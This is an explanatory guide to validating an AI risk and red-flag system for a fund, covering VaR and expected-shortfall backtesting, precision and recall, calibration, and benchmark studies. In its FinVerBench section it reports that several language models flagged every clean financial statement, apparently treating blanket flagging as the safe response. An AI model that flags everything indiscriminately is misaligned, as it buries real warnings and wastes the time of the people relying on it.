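The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sorts banks' models into three zones by their number of exceptions in 250 days: green for up to four, amber (yellow in older texts) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. An amber result could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model. The multiplier on the bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises with each exception in the amber zone (to 1.76 at six, for example), and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also disallow the model.

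These rules do not bind investment funds, but a fund can usefully take the same approach. With six exceptions, the example fund's model passes Kupiec's test but falls in the amber zone. It is sensible for the fund to investigate each exception, as banks must do whatever the zone, and to allow a larger margin for error in the meantime.

The Basel rules also distinguish between two measures of daily profit and loss. Actual profit and loss includes trades made during the day. Hypothetical profit and loss revalues the previous evening's positions at the new day's prices, as if nobody had traded. Banks count exceptions under both measures and use the higher count. A day with a missing VaR also counts as an exception. The example fund especially needs the hypothetical measure. If the officer responds to a flag by selling at ten in the morning and the shares collapse at noon, the actual loss may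 stay below VaR. The flag was useful, but the actual result doesn't test the VaR, because the VaR described the portfolio held the evening before.

A further Basel test checks the positions and valuations behind the estimate. It compares two daily series over 250 days: the profit or loss that the risk model would have calculated from each day's market moves, and the hypothetical result. A trading desk is in the green zone for this test if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. The test uses every day, not only the two or three with exceptions, so it should reveal a missing holding or an out-of-date position file much sooner than the exception count would.

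### Why expected shortfall is harder to test

Most VaR tests depend on a series of exceptions, which record whether each day's loss exceeded VaR. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) note that expected shortfall has no counterpart to this series. Expected shortfall is an average of the losses beyond VaR, so a single loss cannot show whether the estimate was right, and at the 1% level the fund has only two or three such losses a year to average.

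Validators can use a score to rank competing VaR forecasts. On a day when the loss *L* exceeds the forecast *v*, the score is 0.99 × (*L* − *v*), and on any other day it is 0.01 × (*v* − *L*). The true 1% VaR has the lowest expected score, so the model with the lower average score over many days is probably the better one. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true quantity.

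Gneiting proved in 2011 that expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no score is always lowest on average for the correct forecast. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) gives the reason, which an example can illustrate. Portfolio A loses $10 million on 2% of days, portfolio B loses $20 million on 0.5% of days, and neither loses anything on the rest. Both have an expected shortfall of $10 million, which is their average loss over the worst 1% of days. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides which portfolio a fund holds, and the forecaster does not see the result. The fund loses $20 million on 0.25% of days and $10 million on 1% of days, so its expected shortfall is $12.5 million. If a valid score existed, a forecast of $10 million would have the lowest expected score for A and for B, and therefore for the mixture. But the correct forecast for the mixture is $12.5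 million, so no such score can exist. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) notes the practical result, which is that validators cannot identify the best expected shortfall forecast by comparing forecast errors, whatever error function they choose.

The way out is to score both numbers together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. In the example, A has a VaR of $10 million and B a VaR of zero, so the pair separates two portfolios that expected shortfall alone cannot. One score of this kind, for a VaR forecast *v* and a positive expected shortfall forecast *s*, is

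ln *s* + [ *v* + max(*L* − *v*, 0) / 0.01 ] / *s*.

When *v* is the true VaR, the expression in square brackets averages to the true expected shortfall, and the whole score is lowest when *s* equals that shortfall. Validators can use this score to compare the AI system's estimates with a simpler model's on the same days.

Acerbi and Szekely, researchers at the financial data company MSCI, argued that expected shortfall can be back-tested, although many people had taken Gneiting's proof to mean that it could not. Choosing between two models requires a score, but testing one model only requires knowing what its results should look like if it is right. The usual VaR tests do not use elicitability either.

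They proposed three tests, set at the 2.5% level because expected shortfall there roughly equals the 1% VaR when losses follow a normal distribution. The first, *Z*₁, divides the loss on each exception day by that day's expected shortfall forecast and subtracts the average of these ratios from 1. It measures only the size of the losses. The second also takes in how many there were:

*Z*₂ = 1 − (sum of those ratios) / (0.025 × number of days).

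Both statistics should be near zero for an accurate model and negative for one that understates risk. Suppose the fund has nine exceptions to its 2.5% VaR in 250 days, against an expected 6.25, and the losses on those nine days average 1.2 times the forecast expected shortfall. The count easily passes Kupiec's test, with a statistic of 1.09. But *Z*₂ is 1 − (9 × 1.2)/6.25, or about −0.73, just below the limit of −0.7 that Acerbi and Szekely recommend for the 5% level. Their limit for a near-certain failure is −1.8.

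*Z*₂ needs only two stored numbers a day, but it can miss the problem that expected shortfall is supposed to reveal. In one simulation, losses had the same overall volatility as the model predicted but much fatter tails. *Z*₂ detected the error in 12.3% of simulated years, hardly better than the 12.0% for a count of VaR exceptions. The third test, *Z*₃, detected it in 49.1%. It checks where each day's result falls in the model's full predicted distribution, so the firm has to store that distribution every evening. Storing it costs little, and an officer should insist on it from the first day, because a firm that did not save the forecasts may be unable to reconstruct them later. *Z*₃ cannot replace *Z*₂, though, because in another simulation, in which every loss was about 22% larger than predicted, *Z*₂ detected the error in 51.8% of cases and *Z*₃ in only 25.2%.

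Acerbi and Szekely later qualified their claim in *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), which adopts a stricter definition of backtestability, under which a test may involve only the statistic and the outcome. Expected shortfall does not meet this definition because a test such as *Z*₂ also needs the VaR forecast. A bad *Z*₂ result can therefore come from a wrong VaR forecast, so validators should test the VaR forecast first.

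Bank rules have not resolved the matter. Regulators proposed setting capital by expected shortfall while still back-testing VaR, and the trade magazine Risk pointed out in 2014 that this left the tail untested. The current Basel rules still base back-testing on VaR exceptions.

### Checking every day without raising false alarms

All these tests assume that the validators fix the period in advance and test once, but a live system produces new results every evening, and people will check them. If the validators repeat a test at the 5% significance level each day on the growing record, the chance of failing an accurate model at some point rises well above 5%, and failure becomes almost certain if they continue long enough.

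A test based on e-values stays valid however often the forecasts are checked. The e-value can be thought of as the balance of a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets every day that the system's expected shortfall is too low, at odds that are fair if the forecasts are right. In that case, the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so a balance of $20 on any day is evidence against the model.

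Wang, Wang and Ziegel developed bets of this kind for expected shortfall. For a 2.5% forecast *s* and a VaR forecast *v*, each dollar staked returns

*e* = max(*L* − *v*, 0) / (0.025 × (*s* − *v*)).

If both forecasts are right, *e* averages 1. The sceptic stakes only a fraction *h* of the money, so each day multiplies the balance by 1 + *h*(*e* − 1), a form that *On E-Backtesting* (2026) also uses. If the example fund's VaR is 2% of its value, its expected shortfall is 2.4%, and *h* is 0.01, a day without an exception shrinks the balance by 1%. A 3% loss makes *e* equal to 100 and almost doubles the balance. Five such losses in a month of 21 trading days would turn $1 into about $27, alerting the validators without making them wait for the end of the year.

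The method has weaknesses that a vendor may not mention. After 250 days without an exception, the balance in this example would be down to about 8 cents, so a model that then deteriorated would take longer to set off the alarm. Restarting at $1 fixes that, but each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the fund should set the restart and stopping rules when it approves the system. The bet also depends on the VaR forecast. If that forecast is wrong, the balance can grow even when the expected shortfall forecast is right. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) offers a version that needs no VaR forecast, but it relies on assumptions about how losses behave over time that Wang, Wang and Ziegel's method doesn't need. The example fund has both forecasts, so it would do better with the original method.

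### Comparing the system with a simple model

Passing a test does not show that an elaborate model is worth having, since a much simpler one might also pass. Two easy-to-run benchmarks are historical simulation, which applies past market moves to today's positions, and GARCH, which updates its estimate of volatility each day from the size of the latest return.

Recent research gives some reason to compare AI risk estimates with those of a simpler model. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests models trained on large collections of data series from many fields, which can then forecast a new series without further training. Its benchmark is HAR, a simple regression that runs on any laptop and predicts volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly averages. TTM was the most accurate of the foundation models. Sundial has about 150 times as many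 weights as TTM but was only about as accurate as a logarithmic version of HAR at forecasting a day ahead. The larger model was therefore not more accurate than TTM, and the simple regression was hard to beat. The study covers only volatility, which is one input to VaR, and a model can forecast ordinary volatility well and still misjudge the worst 1% of days.

The officer should therefore ask for the comparison on VaR and expected shortfall themselves, with a joint score, on the fund's own portfolio, and for separate results for stressed periods. Suppose volatility doubles overnight and returns follow a normal distribution. A VaR based on the earlier calm would then have exceptions on about 12% of days, or 2.4 in the first 20 trading days, which is nearly a full year's allowance. Historical simulation over 1,000 days would hardly have changed by then, because 20 new days are only 2% of its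 data. GARCH is a fairer test of a system's performance in a crisis, because it would have begun to adjust after the first large return. Look-ahead bias is again a problem if the model's training data include the crisis being tested.

### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

A sound formula does not protect a firm that calculates it wrongly. In 2012 the chief investment office of JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. The bank released its task force's report on the losses in January 2013, and the bank's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that a board committee agreed with the substance of the report.

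The office had begun using a new VaR model early that year. The bank's model reviewers approved it in late January, according to an earlier presentation by the bank, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The presentation adds that the bank temporarily raised the office's VaR limit because it expected the new model to give a lower figure. One London-based analyst had built the model. The task force report, as quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, describes a chain of Excel spreadsheets that someone had to complete by copying and pasting data from one to the next. It also mentions a 23 January email in which the trader who supervised the analyst told him to "keep the pressure" on. According to the magazine CFO, the bank never upgraded its technology to automate the calculation.

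Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) cites the report as saying that a formula error in one of the spreadsheets lowered VaR. The analyst had intended to divide by the average of two numbers, but the formula divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 4 to 5, the change of 1 is 22% of the average but only 11% of the sum. The error therefore halves every such change, and so halves the volatility calculated from them. A US Senate subcommittee also investigated and found that the new model cut the office's calculated risk by 50% overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. That figure is for the whole model, and the formula error may explain only part of it.

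If VaR is half what it should be and losses follow a normal distribution, a 1% VaR has exceptions on about 12% of days, or roughly 31 days a year. A back-test would catch an error of this size, although the same test passes a model with a 2% exception rate three times in four. But validators have to test the spreadsheets that staff use every day, because a test of the analyst's intended formula in separate, cleaner code would not have found the error. The Basel comparison of daily profits could also miss it, because that comparison uses actual market moves and not the volatility estimate.

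The example fund should run its old and new models side by side on the same positions before it switches. If the new model's VaR is half the old model's, the developers should have to trace the difference to particular holdings and assumptions, and nobody should loosen a limit until they have. The validators should also recalculate a few days' VaR independently from the raw prices and compare it with the figure in the report that the officer reads.

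## Scoring the flags: hits, misses and false alarms

Validators score flags by filling in the four counts. Suppose the example fund's system flags 80% of a quarter's 20 adverse events in advance and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980 holdings. The counts are then:

| | Adverse event | No adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

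Recall is 16 in 20, or 80%. Precision, the share of flags followed by an adverse event, is 16 in 115, or about 14%. About six flags in seven are false alarms, because flagging 5% of the 1,980 sound companies produces 99 flags, compared with 16 from the 20 companies that had an adverse event.

An officer should not accept accuracy, the share of all holdings classified correctly, in place of these two figures. This system classifies 1,897 of the 2,000 holdings correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%, while a system that never flags anything would score 99%.

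### Precision and the base rate

If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same system can therefore have almost any precision, depending on where someone tests it.

| Base rate | Precision with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 13.9% |
| 5% | 45.7% |
| 50% | 94.1% |

A vendor who tests a system on 100 known frauds and 100 sound companies can truthfully report 94% precision, even though the system's precision will be 14% at the fund. Base rates in real company data are usually near the top of the table. *V4FinBench* (2026), a public set of more than a million yearly company records from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, has base rates of severe financial distress between 0.19% and 0.36%.

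The base rate also changes over time. If 100 holdings suffer an adverse event in a bad quarter, precision rises to 46% although the system has not improved. To reach even 50% precision in a normal quarter without losing any hits, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8%.

### What 20 events can show

A recall of 80% measured on 20 events is a rough figure. For 16 hits in 20 events, Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. The interval is 65% to 90% for 32 hits in 40 events, and 70% to 87% for 64 in 80, a full year of events. Catching 18 of 20 events rather than 16 is not enough to show that one vendor's system is better than another's.

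Claims that misses are very rare need more evidence. Suppose a vendor says that the system misses fewer than 5% of adverse events. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of *n* events without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. To support the claim, the fund therefore needs 59 events without a miss, which would take about nine months. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 events. Even a system with a true miss rate of 2% would have no misses in 59 events only 30% of the time.

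All these figures assume that each event is a separate piece of evidence, but adverse events often cluster. If a funding scare brings down 12 small lenders in the same week, a system that reacts to the scare may catch all 12 and one that doesn't may miss them all. That is closer to one test than to 12. A common approximation for the effective number of events is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of events in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 20 events in each of four quarters and a modest ρ of 0.1, the year's 80 events are worth about 28. The interval for 64 hits then widens to about 62% to 91%. Nobody will know ρ exactly, so the officer should ask for the four counts by quarter and by sector as well as in total.

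*Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) gives an example of how clustered events can make a result look better than it is. Its classifier warns of market falls of more than 10% within 90 days, and had a recall of 100% on the test data. But the test had only 10 positive windows out of 64, spread over four years. The windows start about three weeks apart, so one market fall can make about four in a row positive, and the ten may represent only two or three falls. The classifier flagged 36 of the 64 windows to catch those ten, a precision of 27.8%. In the 2022 drawdown, its recall was 8.3%. The paper cautions against treating the classifier as a universal early warning.

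### Choosing the threshold

Most systems calculate a score for each holding and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more adverse events and raises more false alarms, so recall and precision usually move in opposite directions. The fund has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each hit.

Acting on a flag pays, on average, if the probability of an adverse event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Suppose that selling and later buying back costs 0.4% of the position, and that selling before an adverse event avoids a loss of 12%. (The avoided loss is well below 30% because some of the fall will have happened before the sale.) The break-even probability is 0.4/12, or about 3.3%, which is equivalent to 29 false alarms for each hit. A precision of 14% is well above that, so the fund can profit from acting on flags even though most of them are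 wrong.

The weakest flags should also meet the 3.3% break-even precision, because the overall average can hide flags that lose money. Suppose the fund lowers the threshold and catches 18 events instead of 16, with 299 false alarms instead of 99. Overall precision is 5.7%, still above break-even, but the 202 extra flags contain only two events, a precision of 1%. Acting on those flags avoids losses worth 24% of one position but costs 81% of one, so the fund should have left the threshold where it was.

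Economists have faced the same problem in predicting financial crises. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) monitored indicators such as exports and the real exchange rate. When an indicator crossed its threshold, they counted it as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. They chose each threshold to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of many missed crises.

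Policymakers rarely know what a missed crisis costs compared with a false alarm, so *Evaluating EWIs*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses a rule that doesn't need those costs. Among the thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises, it selects the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught. Without the two-thirds minimum, the rule could select a threshold so high that it catches only one obvious crisis. The example fund's ratio is 5%/80%, or 0.0625. The ratio would be the same if the base rate were 0.1%, but precision would then be only 1.6% and acting on the flags would lose money. A fund that can estimate its costs should therefore use them.

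Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, put the policymaker's preferences into a loss function:

loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate),

where θ is the weight on missed crises. An indicator's usefulness is min(θ, 1 − θ) minus this loss, which is the improvement over ignoring the indicator. The fund can derive θ from its costs. A missed event forgoes a net saving of 11.6% on 1% of holdings, and a false alarm costs 0.4% on the other 99%, so θ is 0.116/(0.116 + 0.396), or about 0.23. The loss is 0.084 and usefulness is about 0.14. With θ at 0.05, usefulness would be slightly negative and the officer would do better to ignore the flags.

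The record of the crisis indicators justifies only modest expectations. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, Edison revisited the method of Kaminsky and colleagues in 2003 and found that it could identify vulnerable countries, but that it raised many false alarms and could not predict the timing of crises.

### When the system states a probability

A threshold of 3.3% is useful only if the system's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. To check this, the validators group the holdings by stated probability and count the adverse events in each group. If the system gave 40 holdings a probability of 10%, about four should suffer an adverse event, although anything from one to eight would be compatible with good calibration.

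The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, but when events are rare, even a forecast that treats every holding the same can score low. If the event happens to 1% of holdings, giving every holding a probability of 1% scores 0.0099, so the system has to score lower than that.

Suppose it gives each of its 115 flagged holdings a probability of 14% and each of the others 0.2%, both close to the true frequencies. Its score is about 0.0089, roughly 10% better than if it gave every holding 1%. If it instead gives each flagged holding 80%, its score rises to 0.034, more than three times as bad as giving every holding 1%. The flags, recall and precision are the same in both cases, but an officer who believes the 80% will probably sell too much too quickly.

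*Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic problem. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.3 the financial ratios of companies in the four countries that *V4FinBench* covers, and asked it for each company's probability of bankruptcy. Its answers clustered around a few values, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. A fund cannot apply a 3.3% threshold to these answers, because the model hardly distinguishes a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

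Validators can partly correct poor calibration by replacing each stated value with the observed frequency of adverse events among holdings given that value. If 30 of 1,000 holdings marked 0.1 suffered an adverse event, the fund should read 0.1 as 3%. The frequencies must come from the clean window, since a model that has memorized outcomes will look much better calibrated than it is. Recalibration cannot distinguish between holdings with the same stated value, so the 30 get the same 3% as the other 970.

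### Early flags and serious events

A flag that arrives after the shares have dropped 28% is a hit under the fund's definition, although most of the loss has already happened. The validators should record the date of each flag and how far the shares had already fallen, and report recall at several lead times. A system might flag 16 of 20 events at some point but only nine of them at least ten trading days before the shares have fallen 30%. If an officer needs a week to sell a small company's shares, recall at ten days is more useful than overall recall.

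Flags can also come too early to count as hits. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes a system that flagged worsening language in the filings of Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier to Boeing, 11 months before a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024. The example fund would have counted this flag as a false alarm because nothing happened within the quarter. This is a single case, and it doesn't show how many other suppliers' language worsened without any incident.

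The fund could allow more time, but then more flags would be hits by chance. At a base rate of 1% a quarter, about 7.7% of holdings suffer an adverse event within the 24 months that Kaminsky and colleagues allowed, so random flags would have a precision of about 7.7%. The validators should compare the system's precision with that of random flags over the chosen period. They should also count repeated flags on the same holding in a quarter as one. Otherwise a system could turn one lucky hit into a dozen by repeating the flag every week.

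A 31% fall and a 90% fall count equally toward recall. Suppose 16 of the quarter's 20 events are falls of 30% and four are falls of 90%. A system that misses only the four 90% falls has a recall of 80%, and so does one that misses only four of the 30% falls. Weighting each event by the size of the fall gives the first system a recall of 57% and the second 86%. One large fall can dominate the weighted figure, so the validators should report both figures.

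Some systems also grade their flags. The vendor Hudson Labs, according to Pai in *Better Models, Better Content*, codes its flags red, orange or yellow. Red is for recent, serious matters such as restated accounts. Orange is for matters that are older or less serious, or that the model is less confident about. An orange flag could therefore mean a serious matter from two years ago or a doubtful one from last week, which an officer would handle differently. If the fund uses such grades, it should calculate precision for each colour and check that red flags prove correct more often than yellow ones.

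### What the system adds to a simpler screen

A fund can see without a language model that a company's shares are volatile, that they have dropped 20% since last month, or that the spread on its bonds (the extra interest that lenders demand) has doubled. It probably already pays for a vendor's alerts. The officer needs to know how many adverse events the new system catches that these market signals and alerts would miss.

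For a fair comparison, each rival method should produce the same number of flags as the AI system. Suppose a volatility screen flags the 115 most volatile holdings and catches 11 of the quarter's 20 adverse events, ten of which the AI system also caught. The AI system then caught six events that the screen missed, and the screen caught one that the AI system missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight, so one quarter is not enough to show that the AI system is better. A second quarter with the same split would bring the total to 12 to two, which would be fairly convincing evidence.

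Published comparisons usually rank companies or dates by risk and report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The task in *ORCA* (2026) was to predict falls of more than 7% in the US S&P 500 index within ten trading days. Such falls have a base rate of about 0.9%. The proposed model used 206 inputs and had an AUC of 0.711, while HAR, the simple volatility regression, used four inputs and had an AUC of 0.763. The larger model did better only on a combined score that also gave credit for predicting rallies, which an officer who wants warnings does not need.

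A model can also perform worse in volatile markets, when the officer most needs it. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) used the prices of options on individual US companies to predict crashes over the next five days. In the calm period, XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.670 for a simple regression. In the high-volatility period of 2020–2022, XGBoost's AUC was only about 0.55.

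Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, tested whether the text of US companies' annual reports improved a model based on five accounting figures, which is closer to the question a fund should ask. Their text score counts phrases from a dictionary, such as "going concern" and "covenant waiver", and uses no language model. In the test data, 34 companies went bankrupt within a year of their reports. The accounting model ranked 15 of these companies' reports in the riskiest tenth, and adding the text score raised this to 22. The AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.902 (95% interval for the gain 0.035 to 0.111).

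The text apparently adds something, but three details affect how much a fund should expect from it:

- The riskiest tenth contains about 765 reports, so precision there is still only about 3%.
- At least half of the reports have the same ratio of debt to assets, 0.250. This looks like a value filled in for missing data, which would make the accounting model a weaker rival than a fund's own.
- When Zhang and colleagues started from another accounting score, whose AUC was 0.454 and so worse than guessing, the gain from the text was 0.379.

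A vendor can make any system's contribution look large by comparing it with a weak alternative. The fund should choose the alternatives itself and include the alerts it already receives.

### Published tests of AI flags

Fraud models had a false-alarm problem long before language models. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst compared seven fraud models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. At the example fund's costs, a model loses money if it produces more than 29 false alarms per fraud caught. For investors, only the M-Score and, at higher thresholds, the F-Score gave a net benefit. Newer models nearly doubled the M-Score's success rate but raised far more false alarms, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches. Beneish devised the M-Score, so an independent replication would be useful.

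Because nobody can investigate every flagged company, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020) recommends a measure that scores only the top of the ranking. A fund can do something similar by measuring recall over only the highest-ranked flags its staff have time to read.

Language models have not clearly improved on the older methods. Kostrzewa and colleagues compared Llama-3.3 with XGBoost on 20,000 company records. For predictions a year ahead, XGBoost had a precision of 15.0% and a recall of 29.8%, compared with 6.4% and 15.8% for Llama-3.3. XGBoost's AUC on this task was an excellent 0.968, yet 85% of its flags were false alarms. Three years ahead, Llama-3.3 caught 88.9% of cases, but only 0.5% of its flags were correct.

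The same research group then built *V4FinBench* and trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, specifically for the task. Predicting a year ahead, it had an AUC of 0.568, against 0.937 for XGBoost on the same records. TabPFN, an AI model designed for tables of numbers, did much better than Llama-3-8B after extra training, matching or beating XGBoost at the longer horizons. Both Llama models are old, and Kostrzewa and colleagues say that newer reasoning models might do better. The tests also used only financial ratios, while a language model's advantage should be in reading documents.

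*FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models can find errors that the researchers had inserted into financial statements. It also included 43 clean statements. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each recognised only two of these as clean, and seven other models flagged all 43. The last column below shows the precision that some of the better results would give at the example fund's base rate of 1%.

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
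|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| Fixed accounting rules | 51.6% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 4 Scout's recall of 87.1% looks good on its own, but its flags would be about as informative as picking companies at random. *FinVerBench* suggests that a model asked to look for errors may treat flagging everything as the safe response. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every detectable error in this part of the test and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.7%, which would mean about 130 false alarms a quarter at the fund. These models date from 2025, and current ones may be better, but a vendor should still have to show results on clean cases.

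*AuditCopilot* (2025), which used language models to flag suspicious bookkeeping entries in synthetic data, looks more encouraging. The auditors' usual rules raised 942 false alarms. A small model from the French company Mistral raised 12 and found 98% of the planted frauds, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found them all but raised 466 false alarms. However, the prompts included results from Isolation Forest, a conventional method for finding unusual records, and the models' precision depended heavily on those results. The Mistral result therefore reflects the two methods combined, tested on artificial fraud.

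Tests on real fraud are harder to build because few cases are confirmed. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real filings and US enforcement records, and reports that current language models still struggle to combine the figures, management's account and the signs of fraud. Its small number of cases makes comparisons between models less precise. Enforcement records also omit undiscovered frauds, so a correct flag on one would count as a false alarm.

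An officer should also check that published figures are consistent with each other. *Causal and Predictive Modeling of Short-Horizon Market Risk and Systematic Alpha Generation* (2025) reports a precision of 95% and a recall of 82% for predicting market crashes. It acknowledges that these results are in-sample, meaning the model had already seen the outcomes during training. It also reports 93 missed crash weeks and 240 false alarms. With 1,191 crash weeks in the data, those counts would give a precision of 82% and a recall of 92%. The discrepancy would have been easy to see in a table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives.

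### The CFA UK red-flag project

*AI in Investment Management* (Philp, 2026) describes a project much closer to the example fund's system. Carlos Salas presented it in March 2026 at an event that CFA UK, the British society of investment professionals, hosted with partners. An analyst at a smaller investment firm periodically searched a portfolio of very small companies for serious warning signs. The work took more than 40 hours, so the firm could not repeat it often. Salas built an AI agent that gathers and filters news, then has a language model analyse it for red flags. Fixed rules limit what the system can do, and people make the final decisions. The firm can now run the analysis daily in half an hour.

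For small companies that few analysts follow, a daily search could well catch problems that a periodic one finds too late. Philp also reports that tuning reduced false alarms, but gives no figures for hits or misses before and after. A developer can always reduce false alarms by flagging less. If the example fund's system went from 99 false alarms to 40 and from 16 hits to eight, precision would rise from 14% to 17% while recall fell by half.

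The firm may already be able to test for misses using its analyst's earlier searches, which show what a careful person found in the same kind of company. It could run the system on the documents available at the time and see which of those findings the system misses. The test is valid only if the model did not learn the outcomes in training.

### Looking for misses

Misses are easy to count when the adverse event is a fall in price, because the validators can look up the price of every unflagged holding. They are harder to count when the flag concerns something the price may not yet reflect, such as forced labour at a supplier, because someone has to read the documents of companies the system did not flag.

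*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) shows how much a reviewer can miss by checking only flagged items, although it deals with a different task. Its classifier sorted 26,279 passages about AI from US company filings by whether they described actual use of AI in operations. In a sample weighted to represent all the passages, its precision was 80.6% but its recall was only 56.6%. Anyone who had read only the passages the classifier selected would have thought it worked well, because they would not have seen the ones it missed.

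A simple random sample would be inefficient at the example fund. If the 1,885 unflagged holdings include four misses, 200 randomly chosen holdings have only about a 36% chance of including even one. It is better to sample more heavily just below the threshold. The validators could read 100 of the 185 highest-scoring unflagged holdings and 100 of the other 1,700, then weight each finding by the number of holdings it represents. Two misses among the first 100 would suggest 3.7 among the 185. Finding none among the second 100 would still be compatible with almost 50 among the 1,700, so the fund should repeat the exercise every quarter and combine the results. The validators should not know which companies the system flagged, and the holdings they read should include some flagged ones.

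### When acting on a flag hides the outcome

A live system is also harder to score because officers act on its flags. Suppose the officer sells 60 of the 115 flagged holdings, including 12 of the 16 that then suffer an adverse event. If the fund's records follow only the companies it still owns, they will show 55 flags with four hits, plus the four misses. Measured recall falls from 80% to 50% and precision from 14% to 7%. The better the officer is at choosing which flags to act on, the worse the system looks. If the developers retrain the system on these records, it will learn to treat many of its best warnings as false alarms.

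Tracking a company's share price after the fund sells its shares solves most of this, as long as the fund is too small for its own selling to move the price. It does not help if the fund used its influence as a shareholder. If the officer calls the company's board about a flag and the board replaces a dishonest finance director, the shares may never fall. The flag will then be recorded as a false alarm, and nobody can tell it apart from one that was wrong from the start.

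The only way to learn what would have happened if the fund had not acted is to leave some flags alone. CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026) describes investment managers who send a fraction of their trades down inferior routes to test whether their assumptions still hold. The example fund could run a similar test by choosing one in ten of its weaker flags at random and taking no action on them for the quarter. It would probably not want to leave a serious allegation of fraud alone, so for those flags the best evidence comes from a shadow run before the system goes live.

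## Testing whether the suggested actions would have helped

A correct flag can come with a bad suggestion. Suppose the system flags a company at $100 a share and suggests selling. The officer spends a few days checking the flag and finding buyers, then sells at $70 while the price is collapsing. The rest of the sector doesn't move, and the shares recover to $80 by the end of the quarter. The flag was right, but the fund has $10 a share less than if the officer had done nothing.

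The suggested action can also be the wrong kind. Instead of selling, the fund could hedge with a put option, which pays out if the shares fall below a set price. Suppose the option pays 20% of the position's value after an adverse event. At a precision of 14%, buying an option on every flag would return an average of 2.8% of the position's value from those events. If each option costs 4%, the fund loses money unless payouts on smaller falls make up the difference.

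*LiveOption* (2026), a test of language models trading options, gives some reason to doubt suggested hedges. The models' typical returns were negative in every task, including one in which they added options to an existing portfolio. Hedges, like insurance, normally cost money, so a negative return alone does not make a hedge bad. Validators should also check how much it reduced the worst losses. The average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) roughly tripled when the models had no information about the portfolio's holdings. A system that works from an old position file could have the same problem.

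### What the example fund would gain

Suppose the officer follows every suggestion and sells all 115 flagged holdings. As before, selling and later buying back costs 0.4% of each position, and 16 of the sales avoid a further fall of 12%. If one position-point is 1% of one position, the gain is

16 × 12 − 115 × 0.4 = 192 − 46 = 146 position-points.

Each position is one two-thousandth of the fund, so the gain is about 0.073% of the fund's value (7.3 basis points) a quarter. For a $2 billion fund, that is about $1.5 million, before paying for the system and the staff who check its flags.

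This assumes that the 99 holdings sold on false alarms do no better than whatever the fund buys instead. If they beat their replacements by about 1.5%, the gain disappears. They will probably do slightly better, because when 20 of the 2,000 holdings fall 30% behind their sectors, the other 1,980 have to be about 0.3% ahead for the holdings to match their sectors on average. If the replacements are average holdings, this difference alone removes 30 of the 146 position-points.

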